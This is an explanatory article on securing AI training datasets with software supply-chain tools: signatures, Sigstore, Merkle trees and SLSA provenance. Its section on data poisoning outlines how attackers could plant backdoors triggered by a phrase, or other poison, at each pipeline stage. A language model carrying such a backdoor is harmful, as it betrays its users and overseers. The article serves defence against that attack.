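# Applying software supply-chain security frameworks to training datasets

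## What are the software frameworks, and how does a training dataset resemble a software build?

Software supply-chain security protects a program on its way from the people who write it to the people who run it. Developers write source code, a build system compiles it with other people's libraries, and the result is published for users to download. Someone can alter the program at any of these steps. Frameworks such as SLSA, in-toto, Sigstore, SPDX and CycloneDX let users check whether anyone did.

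Developers of AI models have a similar problem with training data, the text, images or other material from which a model learns its behaviour. A large dataset comes from many sources, goes through programs that clean and combine the data, and is then stored where other people may be able to change it. Since 2023, engineers at Google and elsewhere have argued that the tools used to protect programs should also be used for AI models and their data.

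### A program altered on the way to its users

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, which organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. In 2019 intruders broke into the company's own network. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. According to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), by the US Congress's auditing office, GAO, they first injected test code into Orion as a dry run. From February 2020 they injected a backdoor, a hidden program that gives an outsider remote access to the computer it runs on.

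CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the malware of that name, which the intruders had planted on a build server the firm examined. Once a second, the malware checked whether Microsoft's build tool was running. If the tool was compiling Orion, the malware swapped one source file for a version that contained the backdoor, waited for the build to finish, and put the original file back. Before the swap, it checked the original file against an expected fingerprint, probably so that a mismatch would not break the build and alert developers. A developer who read the source code before or after a build would have seen nothing wrong.

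SolarWinds then signed the altered component with its own legitimate certificate, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an advisory from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Customers could download the infected updates from late March to early June 2020, and a security firm found the first evidence only in November. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) reports the company's estimates that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update and that the intruders then broke into fewer than 100 of them. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. The attack was one reason for Executive Order 14028 of May 2021, which aimed to improve federal cybersecurity.

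In the SolarWinds attack, the source code was clean and the signature was genuine, but the program was malicious. Customers had no evidence about the build step, such as which files the compiler had read. SLSA lists SolarWinds as its example of an attack on the build process, and claims only that stricter requirements for the build machine make it harder for an attacker to stay there and to forge the record of the build. An intruder with full control of the machine that writes the record can still write a false one.

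### The vocabulary and the five frameworks

An artifact is any file or set of files that a pipeline uses or produces, such as a program, a dataset or a model. A hash is a short value computed from a file that changes if any bit of the file changes, so two people can compare hashes instead of whole files. For an artifact with many files, a manifest lists each file and its hash.

A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key approved an exact sequence of bytes. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the mark. A signature does not show that the approval was well founded, as Orion's users learned. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, for example that a certain machine built it from certain files. It is only as trustworthy as its attestor, the person, service or device that signs it.

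Provenance is the record of where an artifact came from and which steps and inputs produced it. A bill of materials (BOM) is a machine-readable list of an artifact's components. A software BOM lists code, and an AI BOM also lists models and datasets. SLSA compares the BOM to the ingredient label on a food package, and its own guidelines to the factory hygiene rules and tamper-proof lids that make the label believable. A transparency log is a public, append-only record of signing events that lets people detect later tampering.

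Each of the five frameworks covers a part of this ground.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for grading how well a producer records and protects an artifact's provenance. Google derived it in 2021 from its internal controls on which programs may run on its servers and soon gave it to the Open Source Security Foundation, a cross-industry body.

in-toto is a framework and file format for signed statements about the steps of a supply chain. Its purpose, in in-toto's own summary, is to verify that authorised people carried out each task as planned and that nobody tampered with the product in transit.

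Sigstore is an open-source service for signing artifacts with short-lived keys. A certificate ties each key to a login identity, such as an email address. The signer's software discards the secret key after one use, and Sigstore records the artifact's hash, the signature and the certificate in a transparency log.

SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is an open bill-of-materials (BOM) standard from the Linux Foundation that originally covered software licences, security and composition. Version 3.0 extended it to AI models and datasets, for which it provides fields on licensing, origin and integrity.

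CycloneDX, another BOM standard, began in 2017 in OWASP, a community of software security specialists. The standards body Ecma International published version 1.7 as *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), which covers hardware, services and machine learning models as well as software.

These frameworks overlap. SLSA's provenance is one type of in-toto statement, and another type can contain a BOM in SPDX or CycloneDX format. In a post that SLSA (2023) published, in-toto's maintainers describe the attestations for a single program. Different attestations record the version of the source code, a code review, a test run, the build, the files that the build opened, and the compiler's settings. The project's owners also sign a policy that lists the steps and who may perform each, and a checking program compares the attestations with that policy.

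### How a training dataset takes shape

The example throughout is an invented corpus of 500 million text documents for training a language model. It is one terabyte in size, split into 1,000 files of 1 GB each, with half a million documents per file and an average document size of about two kilobytes. The team that made it combined a web crawl, a dump of an online encyclopedia (a single download of all its articles), and a dataset bought from a vendor.

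The team starts by fetching web pages with a crawler, downloading the encyclopedia dump and receiving the vendor's files. Filtering programs then remove spam, broken pages and text in unwanted languages, and a deduplication program removes duplicate documents. Next the team decides how large a share each source will have and mixes them accordingly. Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from an industry group, gives the example of 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Some teams apply such weights only when training starts, but for the example corpus the team applies them beforehand. Finally, a program splits the result into the 1,000 files so that many machines can read it at once.

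Data poisoning is the planting or altering of training data to change how the trained model behaves. A poisoner might want the model to make errors on one subject, or to carry a backdoor of its own, a behaviour that stays dormant until a certain phrase appears in the input. The Coalition for Secure AI finds openings at every stage of the pipeline:

- Before collection, an attacker can post text on public web pages and wait for a crawler to pick it up. If a dataset holds web addresses instead of the content itself, whoever controls those addresses can change what the next user downloads.
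- During cleaning, a human reviewer can introduce errors on purpose, and an attacker can exploit a bug in an automated tool or slip a compromised library into it.
- During mixing, somebody with access to the configuration can raise the weight of a bad source without touching a single document.
- In storage, anyone with write access can overwrite the finished files.

Only the first of these attacks happens outside the team's own systems. The others resemble what happened at SolarWinds. An intruder on the team's cluster could replace one filtered file just before the mixing program reads it, then restore the original. The team would find nothing wrong with its inputs and would sign 1,000 files that contained the poison.

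### Google's build analogy

The proposal to apply the software methods to machine learning came in two steps. The first was an October 2023 post in which Google described model training as a "build", because it turns input data into output data, and the training data as a "dependency" of that build. Google concluded that SLSA needed no special extensions for machine learning, but conceded that describing dependencies such as datasets needed more work. This version treats the dataset only as an input and doesn't cover how it was made.

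The second step was *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a white paper published in April 2024 by nine people at Google (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024). It defines a build broadly, as any process that turns input artifacts and some parameters into output artifacts. A program that cleans or enriches a dataset fits that definition, just as a compiler does. The data transformation is then the build, the source datasets are among its dependencies, and the new dataset is the resulting package. The comparison applies to the example corpus as follows.

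| Software | Dataset | Example corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and libraries | Source datasets | Web crawl, encyclopedia dump, purchased dataset |
| Build settings | Settings of the transformation | Filter rules, mixture weights |
| Build platform | Machines and programs that process the data | The team's cluster and its cleaning software |
| Package | New dataset | 1,000 files of 1 GB |

A pipeline with several stages becomes a chain of builds, in which the package from one stage is a dependency of the next. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend storing transformed data as a separate dataset, with its own provenance document that links to the original. If a team does this after filtering and again after deduplication, it can later trace the stage at which a suspicious document entered and find which of its other datasets are also affected.

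Machine learning engineers already used the term "lineage" for part of what provenance covers. Chaudhuri and colleagues define lineage as metadata on all the transformations a dataset went through before training, and on the resulting models. Provenance also covers the infrastructure that did the work and includes cryptographic signatures for inputs and outputs. For the example corpus, lineage would list the three sources and the order of the filtering, deduplication and mixing steps. That list would still be accurate after the file swap on the cluster, but provenance with a hash of each input, taken from the bytes the mixing program read, would show that a file did not match the filtering program's output. Google's engineers consider provenance useful for supply-chain protection only if a trusted system writes it during the build, isolated from interference, and signs it.

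By that standard, the company's own data records fell short in 2024. Its white paper stated that data provenance did not yet convey the integrity of the data, and that the company was still investigating signatures for datasets. It also listed as an open question whether SLSA needs additional fields for data, a more cautious position than in the company's post the year before. The white paper is a design argument from a company with long experience of the software version of these records, and it reports no trial in which the data records caught a poisoned dataset.

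### Where the analogy is strained

Size is the most obvious difference. Many organisations have a second developer read each change to a program. SLSA's guarantees depend on this review, because they are meant to let people who trust the reviewed source code also trust the finished program. Nobody can review the example corpus this way, since one person spending ten seconds on each document would need about 158 years without a break. The corpus's size also means the team must choose how detailed to make its records. It could record only the corpus's name, or 1,000 file hashes, which take up 32 kilobytes with the common SHA-256 method. A hash for every document would take up 16 gigabytes, but would let the team check later whether a particular text was in the corpus. Chaudhuri and colleagues do not settle which level of detail between these extremes the industry should adopt.

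Datasets also change more than programs do, and less tidily. Version control for data is immature, so people clean, copy and extend a dataset without giving it a new version number. Many software teams run their builds on a hosted service that follows a fixed script, but much of the work on a dataset consists of ad hoc steps that no central configuration records. Google's engineers distinguish two kinds of data. A dataset that a team imports, cleans and stores at intervals can have signatures and provenance much like any other artifact. Data that a system writes continuously, such as anonymised search logs, may need a more specialised approach. The encyclopedia dump and the purchased dataset belong to the first kind. The crawl belongs to it only once the team has stored a snapshot, a copy of the pages at one moment, and the web keeps changing afterwards.

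The last difficulty is at the start of the chain. SLSA aims to trace every software package back to source code, which is static and can be analyzed. In the example corpus, the vendor could sign its delivery and the encyclopedia's publisher could post hashes of the dump, but the web pages come from many site owners, none of whom signed anything. The earliest hash of such a page is the one the crawler's operator computes on arrival, which can show only that the page has not changed since. SLSA also does not address deliberately malicious producers, including anyone who publishes poisoned data on their own website. To defend against poison from outside, Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend cleaning the data early in the pipeline.

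## How is a large dataset signed so that any later change shows?

The team behind the example corpus now has 1,000 finished files and wants anyone who trains on them, even ten years from now, to be able to tell whether a single byte has changed. A program hashes every file and writes the hashes into a manifest, which the team then signs. The signature covers a few dozen kilobytes instead of a terabyte, so signing is quick and hashing takes nearly all the time. Signing doesn't detect poison that was in the files before they were hashed.

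### Signing with a login instead of a stored key

With conventional signing, the team would have to create a secret key, guard it for years and replace it if it leaked. Google doubts that the average developer wants to do this, which is one reason it recommends Sigstore as the default way to sign models. Sigstore's method is called "keyless" because nobody has to store a key. The steps below come from *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore's 2025 post launching version 1.0 of its model-signing software. The same steps work for a dataset.

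1. The signer logs in. A person uses a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and an automated job uses an identity from the platform it runs on. The login provider issues a token, a short-lived signed statement of who logged in.
2. The signer's software creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the login identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one artifact, so a large dataset's manifest should be ready beforehand.
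3. The software signs the manifest with the secret key, then discards the key.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in its public transparency log and returns a proof of inclusion, a few hashes which show that the log contains the entry.
5. The signer publishes the signature, the certificate and the proof next to the data.

Anyone who downloads the corpus must tell the checking program which identity should have signed it and which login provider vouches for that identity. The software has no default for either, because a valid signature from a stranger gives no assurance about the data. The program checks that the certificate came from Sigstore's authority and contains the expected identity, that the signature matches the manifest, and that the log contains the entry. It then hashes the files and compares the results with the manifest. The certificate has usually expired by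 this time, but the program only requires it to have been valid at the recorded time of signing.

According to Sigstore's documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* (October 2025), the signing identity of an automated job on GitHub's build service is a web address that includes the repository, the workflow file and the branch. A verifier who requires that address will reject a signature that an employee of the same company made on a laptop.

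Sigstore removes the risk of a stolen long-term key, but a stolen login is still dangerous. Someone who takes over the team's account can sign a poisoned version that will pass every check. The forged signature does appear in the transparency log under the team's identity, so the team can find it by checking the log. Sigstore advises signers to monitor the log and was still developing a tool for this in October 2025. The log can also expose a dishonest signer who gives different versions to different users, but only if someone notices that two versions were signed. Google's claim that the log rules this out is, strictly speaking, too strong.

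The public log also reveals the signer's email address or project name. Teams that object can run a private Sigstore service, which the signing software has supported since version 1.1.0, according to Sigstore's *Releases*.

### The OMS file

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a standard format for the result. OMS comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and keeps the signature in a separate file, so nobody has to modify or repackage the data. For the example corpus, an OMS file would contain:

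- a manifest with the path and hash of each of the 1,000 files
- one signature over the whole manifest
- whatever else a verifier needs, which with Sigstore means the certificate and the proof of inclusion

The manifest is an in-toto statement. Signers can use a company's own certificates, self-signed certificates or bare keys instead of Sigstore. With a bare key, the verifier must get the matching public key from a trustworthy source.

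A single signature over the manifest gives more protection than signing each of the 1,000 files separately. If the team had signed each file separately both this year and last year, an attacker could replace one of this year's files with last year's signed version, and all 1,000 signatures would still be valid. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) makes a similar argument for models and adds that separate signatures complicate verification. The manifest also pairs each file's path with its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains, so the check fails if someone swaps the names of two files.

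CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and verifying as late as possible. If the team signs only on upload, an insider can alter a file between splitting and upload, and the signature will cover the altered file. If a user verifies the corpus on arrival but trains on it a month later, that verification won't detect changes made during the month.

### Dataset support is still planned

In July 2026, OMS was still a format for signing models, and OpenSSF had yet to add proper support for datasets. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, said in that month's episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that the group still wanted to add dataset signing. Google and Sigstore had named datasets as a future extension in April 2025. That June, Maruseac and colleagues included datasets among the files that one OMS signature can cover along with a model's weights.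 In July, Maruseac (2025) proposed a single manifest for models, datasets and related files in *From Model to Trust*. In September, CoSAI expected the approach to work for datasets "once the software components are in place".

The signing library treats a model as a collection of files in a directory, whatever those files contain, so the team can already run it on the corpus and get a signature that covers every byte. However, the OMS file would describe the corpus as a model, so a program that searches a company's records for datasets could miss it. To support datasets, Maruseac expects to change almost nothing except the predicate, the part of an in-toto statement that identifies what kind of claim it is.

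The working group also plans to put all the attestations about an artifact into one file, and it won't release version 2 of the format until that is done. It has considered a text file with one attestation per line, but anyone could delete a line. Teams that sign datasets before the format settles may have to sign them again. Version 1.0 caused compatibility problems for some early adopters who had already put a test format into production. According to Sigstore, version 1.0.1 restored support for the old signatures "bug for bug".

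### A flat manifest or a Merkle tree

OMS uses a flat manifest, a list with one entry per file. To check one file, a user downloads the whole list (32 kB of hashes for the example corpus, plus the file names) and checks its signature. The user then hashes the file and compares the hash with the file's entry in the list.

A Merkle tree lets a user check one file without the full list. The program joins the 1,000 file hashes in adjacent pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 500 hashes. It repeats this until one hash remains, called the root, which the team signs.

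To prove that a file belongs to the corpus, the team supplies the hash next to the file's own hash in the bottom row, then the hash next to that pair's hash in the row above, and so on up the tree. The user hashes the file, combines the result with each supplied hash in turn, and checks that the final result equals the signed root. A tree of 1,000 files has ten levels below the root, so the proof needs ten 32-byte hashes, or 320 bytes.

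This saving hardly matters when the team hashes whole files, because another 32 kB adds little to a 1 GB download. The tree becomes useful when the team hashes every document.

| Items hashed | Hashes in a flat manifest | Merkle proof for one item |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 files | 32 kB | 10 hashes, 320 bytes |
| 500 million documents | 16 GB | 29 hashes, 928 bytes |

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a tree of this kind for training data. The developer would hash each document and sign the root, and could later prove to an auditor or a court that one document was in the corpus without disclosing the others. Sharif submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, as an individual draft that expired in October 2026.

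Such a proof works only for an exact match. To check whether the corpus contained one of its articles, a newspaper would need the text as the team's cleaning programs left it, not as it appeared on the website. An ordinary Merkle tree also can't prove that a document is absent. To prove absence, the team would have to sort the documents by hash before building the tree, or reveal the whole list.

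CoSAI suggests that the software could also compute a root hash from the OMS manifest, so that other records, such as SLSA attestations, can refer to the whole artifact by one short value.

### What happens when files change

Suppose an attacker with write access to the storage replaces one of the 1,000 files. The verifier's program computes a hash that differs from the one in the manifest, so the check fails. If the attacker also edits the manifest, the signature no longer matches it. If the attacker then signs the edited manifest, the new signature is valid but comes from the wrong identity. With a Merkle tree, the replacement changes the file's hash and the ten hashes above it, including the root.

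If someone adds a file, all 1,000 original files still match, but by default the check fails because the software builds a manifest of everything in the directory and compares it with the signed one. Version 1.1.0 introduced an option to ignore files that the signed manifest doesn't list. If a user turns this on, the corpus passes the check despite the extra file, and a training program that reads the whole directory will read that file too.

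Excluded paths can create the same kind of gap. The software skips version-control files by default, and signers can exclude others. The example in Sigstore's documentation page *model_signing.hashing* leaves out a README file. Since version 1.1.0, the signature file has recorded which files the signer excluded, and the verifying software can skip them automatically. A training program can avoid both problems by opening only the files in the signed manifest.

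The team may also need to change the corpus itself, for example to remove a document after a legal complaint. It then rewrites the file that contains the document, computes a new hash for that file and signs a new manifest. The other 999 hashes stay the same. Comparing the two manifests shows which file changed, but not what changed inside it.

All of this depends on the checking software working. Sigstore lists a bug, fixed in version 1.0.1, that made the command-line tool report success when verification had failed. The tool also returned the exit code for success, so an automated pipeline would have carried on with the altered files.

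### How long hashing takes

Sigstore's *Model Transparency* (2023), an early description of the signing project, lists signing times for five models. Signing took 1 second for the smallest model, at 8 kB, 1.6 seconds for a 3.3 GB model, and 2.1 seconds for a 14 GB model. Verifying the 14 GB model took 1.8 seconds. Much of the signing time is probably fixed overhead, such as contacting Sigstore, since even the 8 kB model took a second.

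Signing 14 GB in 2.1 seconds is a rate of about 6.7 GB per second. The table below uses that speed and a slower one, because a program can't hash data faster than it can read it from storage.

| Speed | 1 TB | 1 PB (1,000 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 GB per second | 2.5 minutes | 42 hours |
| 1 GB per second | 17 minutes | 12 days |

These are rough estimates, since 1 TB is about 70 times the size of the largest model in the test. The work is easy to divide, because no file's hash depends on another's. At the higher speed, 100 machines could hash a petabyte in about 25 minutes if the storage kept up. The software can also split very large files into shards, 1 GB each by default, and hash the shards in parallel. This would not speed up the example corpus, because its files are already that size. Version 1.1.0 added BLAKE3, a hash function designed to use many processor cores at once.

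The team hashes the corpus once, but everyone who verifies it must hash it again. Verifiers can avoid a separate pass by hashing the data while reading it for another purpose, such as copying it to the training machines.

### Checking a small part of a dataset

Some users need only a slice of a very large file and want to check it without reading the rest. Kautz presented an open-source tool for this, Terrapin, in the 2024 conference talk *Guardians of the Dataverse*. It cuts a dataset into 2 MB chunks, hashes each chunk and writes the hashes one after another into a new file. It then cuts up and hashes that file in the same way, repeating until only one 32-byte hash is left.

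The example corpus would have 500,000 chunks, whose hashes take up 16 MB. The file of hashes splits into eight chunks, whose own hashes take up 256 bytes, and hashing those 256 bytes gives the final hash. For a petabyte, Kautz calculates 16 GB of hashes in the first layer, 256 kB in the second and 32 bytes at the end. This is also a Merkle tree, but each hash covers tens of thousands of hashes below it instead of two.

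To check 1 GB from the middle of that petabyte, a user needs less than 2.3 MB of hashes: the final hash from a signed attestation, the 256 kB layer, and one 2 MB chunk of the 16 GB layer. The user checks the 256 kB layer against the final hash, the 2 MB chunk against the 256 kB layer, and the data against the 2 MB chunk. Terrapin also puts each chunk's length in front of it before hashing, which exposes when the hashing program silently received too little data.

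Fixed chunks work well when someone overwrites data in place, because the changed hash narrows the search to 2 MB, but badly when someone inserts text. One extra sentence near the start of a file shifts everything after it, so nearly every later chunk gets a new hash even though the text is otherwise the same. If the team runs Terrapin on each of its 1,000 files separately, an insertion in one file can change only that file's chunk hashes.

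### Credentials from the media world

Two other designs for signing datasets grew out of work on photographs and video. In 2021, Microsoft researchers Stokes, England and Kane adapted an existing media authentication system for machine learning in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. They called the result VAMP and built it as a web service.

A dataset's creator signs a VAMP manifest that contains one hash for a small dataset or a series of chunk hashes for a large one. The manifest can also point to the manifests of its source datasets. The service stores each manifest, or its hash, in an append-only ledger and returns a receipt, much as Sigstore returns a proof of inclusion.

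VAMP could also check data during training. Training programs usually read data in small batches, and a manifest with a hash for each batch would let the program check every batch just before using it. But engineers usually try several batch sizes before choosing one, so the creator would have to compute a separate set of hashes for each possible size. Stokes and colleagues give no timings for datasets, so it is unclear how long this would take.

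They hoped that their requirements would feed into C2PA, the standard for Content Credentials, which are signed labels that record where a picture or video came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites their paper and describes a credential for training datasets. Text files have no place to embed a credential, so the creator stores it in a separate file with the address and hash of each item. A large dataset can have several levels of credentials. In C2PA's worked example, a top-level credential lists three partitions, for training, testing and evaluation, each containing one video. C2PA recommends credentials for each partition because an attacker can also poison a model by moving items between partitions or changing the order in which the model is trained on them.

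The C2PA format is most useful for images and video, because each file can keep the credential its creator attached. The documents in the example corpus have no such credentials, so using C2PA would give the team another list of 1,000 addresses and hashes. CoSAI considered C2PA manifests as an alternative basis for model signatures, but found that they do more than signing requires.

### Signatures that must last for years

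Models trained on the corpus may stay in use for a decade, and a court may ask about the data even later. By then the signing key may have leaked, or researchers may have broken the signature algorithm.

A signature's own date can't be trusted because, as Stokes and colleagues point out, an attacker can set the signing computer's clock to any time. If the team used a long-lived key and it leaked in 2030, the thief could sign a false manifest and date it 2026. To prevent this, the team can send the signature's hash to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. Verifiers can then accept signatures timestamped before the leak and reject later ones. The team should store the timestamp, the certificate, the log's proof and the services' public keys with the corpus, because the services may have shut down by the time someone checks.

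A sufficiently large quantum computer could also break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind many current signatures by working out the secret key from the public one. Discarding the secret key, as Sigstore's software does, wouldn't prevent this, because the public key remains in the log. Sharif uses an elliptic-curve algorithm and defers moving to ML-DSA, a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers. Version 1.1.1 of the model-signing software accepts only elliptic-curve keys when the signer keeps the key on a hardware device.

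Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant algorithms and to make algorithms easier to replace. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not identify the algorithms. Newer algorithms can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although no production system was at risk.

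The team should therefore expect to sign the corpus more than once. While people still trust the old algorithm, the team checks the old signature, signs the manifest again with a new algorithm, and gets a new timestamp that covers both signatures and the old timestamp. If the team waits until someone breaks the old algorithm, it can no longer tell a genuine old signature from a forged one. The 1,000 data files stay as they are, because OMS keeps the signature in a separate file. If the weakness is in the hash function instead, the team must reread the whole corpus to compute new hashes.

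## Can build provenance record how a dataset was made?

A signature on the 1,000 files shows that nobody has changed them since the team signed. It doesn't show how the team made them, such as which crawl they came from, which program removed the duplicates or how large a share each source received. Provenance is meant to record this. SLSA offers a grading scheme and a record format for single steps, and in-toto offers a way to check a whole chain of steps. Neither needs changes to describe a data pipeline, but a record can meet SLSA's highest build level without containing the hash of any input dataset.

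### The Build track

SLSA version 1.2 has two tracks. The Build track covers builds, which for the example corpus means filtering, deduplication, mixing and splitting. Each Build level includes the requirements of the level before it. The Source track covers changes that people make to a repository.

| Build level | Requirement | Threat | In the example pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the artifact was made, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes (anyone can forge the record) | Each stage writes a record automatically |
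| 2 | A hosted platform writes and signs the record | Tampering after the build, and people who fear dismissal or prosecution | The cluster's job service writes and signs the record, not the engineer who started the job |
| 3 | The platform isolates each run and keeps the signing key away from the user's programs | Tampering during the build by insiders, other users of the platform or thieves with a stolen login | Each stage runs on fresh machines, and the cleaning programs can't reach the key |

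Level 1 would help if someone ran the mixing program on last month's crawl by mistake, because the record would not match the expected inputs. Level 2 rules out work on an individual's own computer, so if an engineer cleans the vendor's files on a laptop, that step can't reach Level 2, however careful the engineer is. To forge a Level 2 record, someone has to attack the platform deliberately, though according to SLSA this may be easy.

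Level 3 would probably force the largest changes on a data team. The platform has to create a new environment for every run, and if a job runs on many machines, all of them count as part of that environment. A team that reuses one long-running cluster for many jobs would fail, because malware left behind by one job could alter the next. Stored intermediate results must not affect the output. The platform also must not let anyone steer a running job from outside unless the record captures what they did, so an engineer couldn't connect to a live deduplication job and adjust it by hand without a record of the changes. These requirements don't restrain the platform's administrators, whom users have to judge separately.

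SLSA Level 3 requires a complete list of the parameters that a user passed to the job, but only a best effort at listing the files that the job read. This gap matters more for datasets than for programs. If a parameter names the filtered crawl, the record must include that name but can lack the crawl's hash. If the cleaning script downloads a dataset from an address written in its code, the record may not mention the dataset at all. SLSA's first draft had a fourth level that required fixed inputs, no undeclared inputs, a complete list of dependencies and reproducible output. SLSA now treats these as ideas for a future version, although a data team would want the complete list of dependencies most.

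The levels also cover one build at a time, so the finished corpus can reach Level 3 even if the vendor supplied no provenance. This rule is meant to let producers improve their own builds without waiting for every supplier to do the same.

Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest three ways to record what a job actually read. A team can add logging to the software libraries that load and save datasets, but it is hard to cover every way a program can read a file. It can also search the low-level logs of all file accesses, but those entries are often hard to match to particular datasets. Their ideal method is to run each job in a sandbox that blocks every file the job did not declare beforehand, but this works only if the organisation makes everyone use the sandbox.

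### The Source track and a versioned dataset

SLSA defines a source as something that people wrote or reviewed directly, and traces provenance no further back. The team's filter rules fit this definition, but the crawled pages do not, because nobody on the team wrote or read them. The team can still keep the pages in a versioned repository. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) name DVC and lakeFS as tools for this. Each saved version gets a permanent reference that the team can cite in a later training run.

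Applied to such a repository, the four Source levels would mean the following:

- Level 1 requires version control. Each version of the data needs an identifier that always refers to the same content, so a shared folder that people overwrite would fail.
- Level 2 requires a permanent history and an attestation for each new version, with who made it, when, and which controls applied. An attacker could no longer add poison, wait for a training run to read it and then erase the evidence.
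- Level 3 requires the repository to enforce the organisation's own rules automatically. It might reject any new version that hasn't passed a scan for malformed files.
- Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change.

Level 4 is realistic for the pipeline's code and settings, where changing a mixture weight takes one line, but not for the crawl, which is far too large for anyone to review. SLSA lets an organisation exempt trusted automated accounts from review, and a crawler could qualify, but SLSA also lists the takeover of such an account among its threats. In another of its examples, a project exempts documentation files from review and an attacker submits a malicious program disguised as documentation. A team that exempts "data files" runs the same risk if its list of blocked websites counts as data. It is safer to keep code and settings in one repository at Level 4 and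 the bulk data in another at Level 2 or 3.

Deleting old content can break provenance records, and this problem is more common with datasets than with software. SLSA allows an organisation to erase content from a repository's history only for legal or privacy reasons, and a team with 500 million documents by other people should expect requests to do so. In Git, a version control system, each version's identifier depends on the versions before it. Erasing one old document therefore changes every later identifier, and provenance records that cite the old identifiers then refer to versions that no longer exist.

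### A record for the deduplication step

The record below describes the deduplication of the example corpus in SLSA's format. It omits the lines that identify the format, shortens the hashes and uses invented names. A real record would normally use web addresses for the build type and the builder.

```json
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "deduplicated/manifest", "digest": { "sha256": "9c41..." } }
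  ],
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "example:deduplicate-text:v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "crawl": "crawl-filtered",
        "encyclopedia": "encyclopedia-filtered",
        "purchased": "vendor-filtered",
        "settings": "pipeline-settings/dedup.yaml"
      },
      "internalParameters": { "machines": 200 },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "crawl-filtered", "digest": { "sha256": "17be..." } },
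        { "name": "encyclopedia-filtered", "digest": { "sha256": "a350..." } },
        { "name": "vendor-filtered", "digest": { "sha256": "4d77..." } },
        { "name": "pipeline-settings", "digest": { "gitCommit": "e02d..." } },
        { "name": "dedup-program", "digest": { "sha256": "b6f8..." } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "example:team-cluster" },
      "metadata": {
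        "invocationId": "dedup-0412",
        "startedOn": "2026-03-02T08:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-03-02T13:20:00Z"
      },
      "byproducts": [
        { "name": "removed-documents", "digest": { "sha256": "c19a..." } }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

- `subject` identifies the output by its hash. Because the output has many files, the record uses the hash of their manifest.
- `buildType` identifies the kind of process and should lead to a document that explains the parameters.
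- `externalParameters` holds everything the user chose for this run. SLSA treats these values as untrusted, because an attacker could request a genuine run with harmful settings. A verifier has to compare each one with the expected value and should reject any it doesn't recognise.
- `internalParameters` holds what the platform chose, such as the number of machines. Verifiers can skip these values, since they already trust the platform.
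- `resolvedDependencies` lists the exact artifacts that the run used: three filtered datasets, one version of the settings and the deduplication program.
- `builder` identifies the platform, including all the software, hardware and people that users must trust. A verifier should accept a signature only from a signer that it has approved for that particular builder.
- `metadata` and `byproducts` help with later investigations. The byproduct here is a list of the documents that the program removed.

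The record doesn't show the similarity threshold, the degree of overlap at which the program treats two documents as duplicates. That number is in `dedup.yaml`. SLSA recommends keeping settings in version-controlled files, because a verifier can then check one hash instead of dozens of values.

Matching hashes link the records for different steps. The hash 17be under `crawl-filtered` should also appear as the subject of the filtering step's record, and the mixing step's record should list 9c41 among its dependencies.

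### The CIFAR-10 trial

Sigstore has hosted a public trial of SLSA for machine learning, *SLSA for Models*, in a repository that dates from August 2023. The trial trains a small model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny images in ten categories, and generates provenance for the trained model. Its developers present it as a proof of concept that protections against attacks like SolarWinds also work for machine learning.

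In Sigstore's *SLSA for Models in GitHub Actions*, training runs as a job on GitHub's build service. The job computes the hash of its output and passes it to a separate program, the generator, which writes and signs the record. SLSA (2022) introduced this generator for files of any kind, so it could also sign a record for a dataset. A sample check of a finished model confirms that the signature is in the transparency log, an approved version of the generator wrote the record, the code came from a particular commit, and the model file matches the record, but the check's output contains no information about the pictures used for training.

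The full record probably doesn't identify the training data either. The generator uses an older version of the format, in which the list of dependencies is called "materials". The example in SLSA's documentation has two entries, the code repository at one commit and the machine's system image, and a separate field marks the list as incomplete. Unless the developers stored CIFAR-10 in the repository, neither its hash nor its address would appear. A second version of the trial, *SLSA for Models on Google Cloud Platform*, has separate tasks for copying the code, building the model and uploading it, but none for fetching the data.

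A user could read the training code at the recorded commit and probably learn that it downloads CIFAR-10, but couldn't tell whether the downloaded images were genuine. The trial shows that existing tools can tie a model to the code that trained it, but a team that also wants to tie the model to its dataset would have to hash the dataset before training and add the hash to the record themselves.

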